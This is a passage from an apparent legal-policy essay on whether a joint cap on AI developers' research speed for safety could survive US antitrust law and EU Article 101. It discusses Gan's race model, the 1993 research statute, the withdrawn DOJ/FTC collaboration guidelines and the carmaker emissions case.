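A joint safety standard would have to be a minimum that developers could exceed. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former antitrust official, warned that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to a charge of quality-fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products.

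The race model helps the developers if the customers also argue that each developer should slow down by itself. In Gan's calibration, one developer that slowed to 10% alone would reduce risk by only about 30% as much as the cap would.

Another alternative is to publish all capability research, which in Gan's model slows developers even more than the 10% cap does. The developers could object that, in practice, publication would be incomplete and would help foreign rivals.

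A shorter or narrower cap may be the customers' best proposal. It could apply only after a system failed a test, and expire unless the auditor found the danger remained. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court said defendants need not use the least restrictive means, so the customers would have to show that such a cap could achieve roughly the same benefit.

### How the model would fare as evidence

The customers would also challenge the model's inputs, its sensitivity to assumptions and its record of prediction, as litigants did in the earlier cases.

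Developers' records would show how much computing power each uses for research, safety and customers, but the model's other inputs would remain assumptions, including the chance of catastrophe, the returns to safety research and the advantage of finishing early. Goldstein and Salib argue that a company with more users does not automatically pull ahead, because AI progress now depends less on user data than on the virtual environments in which engineers train their systems. The customers could use this argument to dispute a large prize for finishing first.

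Other evidence could help both sides. White House economic official Ryan Baasch said in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) that there were at least five frontier laboratories and that every week one overtook another on some benchmark. The customers could use this to argue that competition is working and leads do not last. The developers could use it to argue that the race is close. In the 2013 model, a closer race lowers safety when capabilities are public.

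The direction of Gan's main result is fairly robust, but the benefit of a 10% cap depends on how much finishing early matters, which nobody has measured. If it matters half as much as Gan assumes, developers would put only 8% of their computing power into research without any agreement, so the cap would change nothing. If it matters twice as much, they would put in 95% and run an 81% risk, which the cap would lower by 29 percentage points. The developers' records could at least rule out the first case by showing that they had been using far more than 10%.

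The customers could use Fudenberg and Koh's model to question whether the developers need a contract. In that model, a contract is most useful when the hazard is intermediate and each firm needs assurance about the other. The developers would therefore have to prove both that the danger exists and that it falls within that range.

Race models do worst on prediction. Gan's calibration assumes the racing speed instead of predicting it, both preregistered predictions failed in the experiment with human players, and companies' recent pauses have several possible explanations. A judge might still let an economist explain why developers could find it hard to slow down alone, but could reasonably exclude a claim that the cap would lower the risk by 23 points.

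The last requirement is a legally recognized benefit. A higher chance that customers receive a working product might qualify, but saving the lives of people outside the market probably would not. Gan's model leaves out prices and consumer demand, which matter most in court, so the economist would have to add them.

### The research statute and the missing guidelines

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects some research partnerships between competitors. Courts must judge a contract to carry out a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies in advance are also liable only for actual damages instead of three times that amount.

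Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover work such as designing safety tests together or exchanging technical benchmarks. A pause may fall outside it, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide products. It also excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, as the cap does. Holland & Knight likewise describe the protection as only partial.

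Routing the cap through the auditor might not help either. Felstead asks whether a mutual auditor could count as a standards development organisation, a type of body that has had similar protection since 2004. But that protection does not extend to the companies that take part in the organisation.

Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate exemption for exchanging information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The exemption is modelled on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats, and its wording would not clearly cover a promise to train more slowly.

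The Justice Department and the FTC have also withdrawn their general guidelines from 2000, which applied the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably necessary to a beneficial joint project. The guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would presume lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, and another covered research when at least three independent efforts could compete with it. Three leading developers would probably exceed the 20% limit. If there are only five frontier laboratories, the cap would leave two independent efforts, and the research safety zone required three.

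The FTC and DOJ withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), they said the document did not account for technologies such as AI and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. The FTC voted 3 to 2 for the withdrawal. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, later said the decision had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Steptoe's *DOJ and FTC seek public input for guidance on business collaborations*.

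DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public on 23 February 2026 what new guidance should contain. The developers could ask the Justice Department to review their contract before they carried it out. But neither a favourable reply nor new guidelines would stop private customers from suing, and a later administration could change enforcement priorities.

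Agencies have little earlier work to draw on. Choi and colleagues observe that authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan have published reports on competition in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind other AI products, but none has systematically examined how competition affects safety.

Gan cites Crowell & Moring as saying that even the White House Accord, which doesn't limit any signatory's speed, may raise antitrust questions. The signatories' regular meetings on safety standards could give them an opportunity to discuss a cap on speed.

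### The same contract in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable, and the agreement must not let its members eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

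European law gives the developers more room to discuss safety. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, some benefits to society can count if consumers in the affected market are a large part of the group that benefits. A global catastrophe would harm AI customers along with everybody else, so reducing its probability might meet this condition. The developers would still have to show that a cap on research promotes progress, that no milder measure would work, and that enough competition would remain. The last requirement again conflicts with the claim that outsiders could not undo the cap's effect on safety.

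According to Clubic, the Commission has already fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers would differ because it would hold back capability to gain safety, while the carmakers withheld an environmental benefit. But the case shows that a restriction among competitors can be punished even when they add it to legitimate technical cooperation.

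In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine several proposals for cooperation, mainly under EU law. One is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project close to building AGI. They find conflicts with competition law but think companies can reduce them through careful design. Felstead raises a similar concern about OpenAI's promise under US law. Only ceasing to compete might count as an independent decision, but assisting a rival would probably require the rival's consent and so create an agreement.
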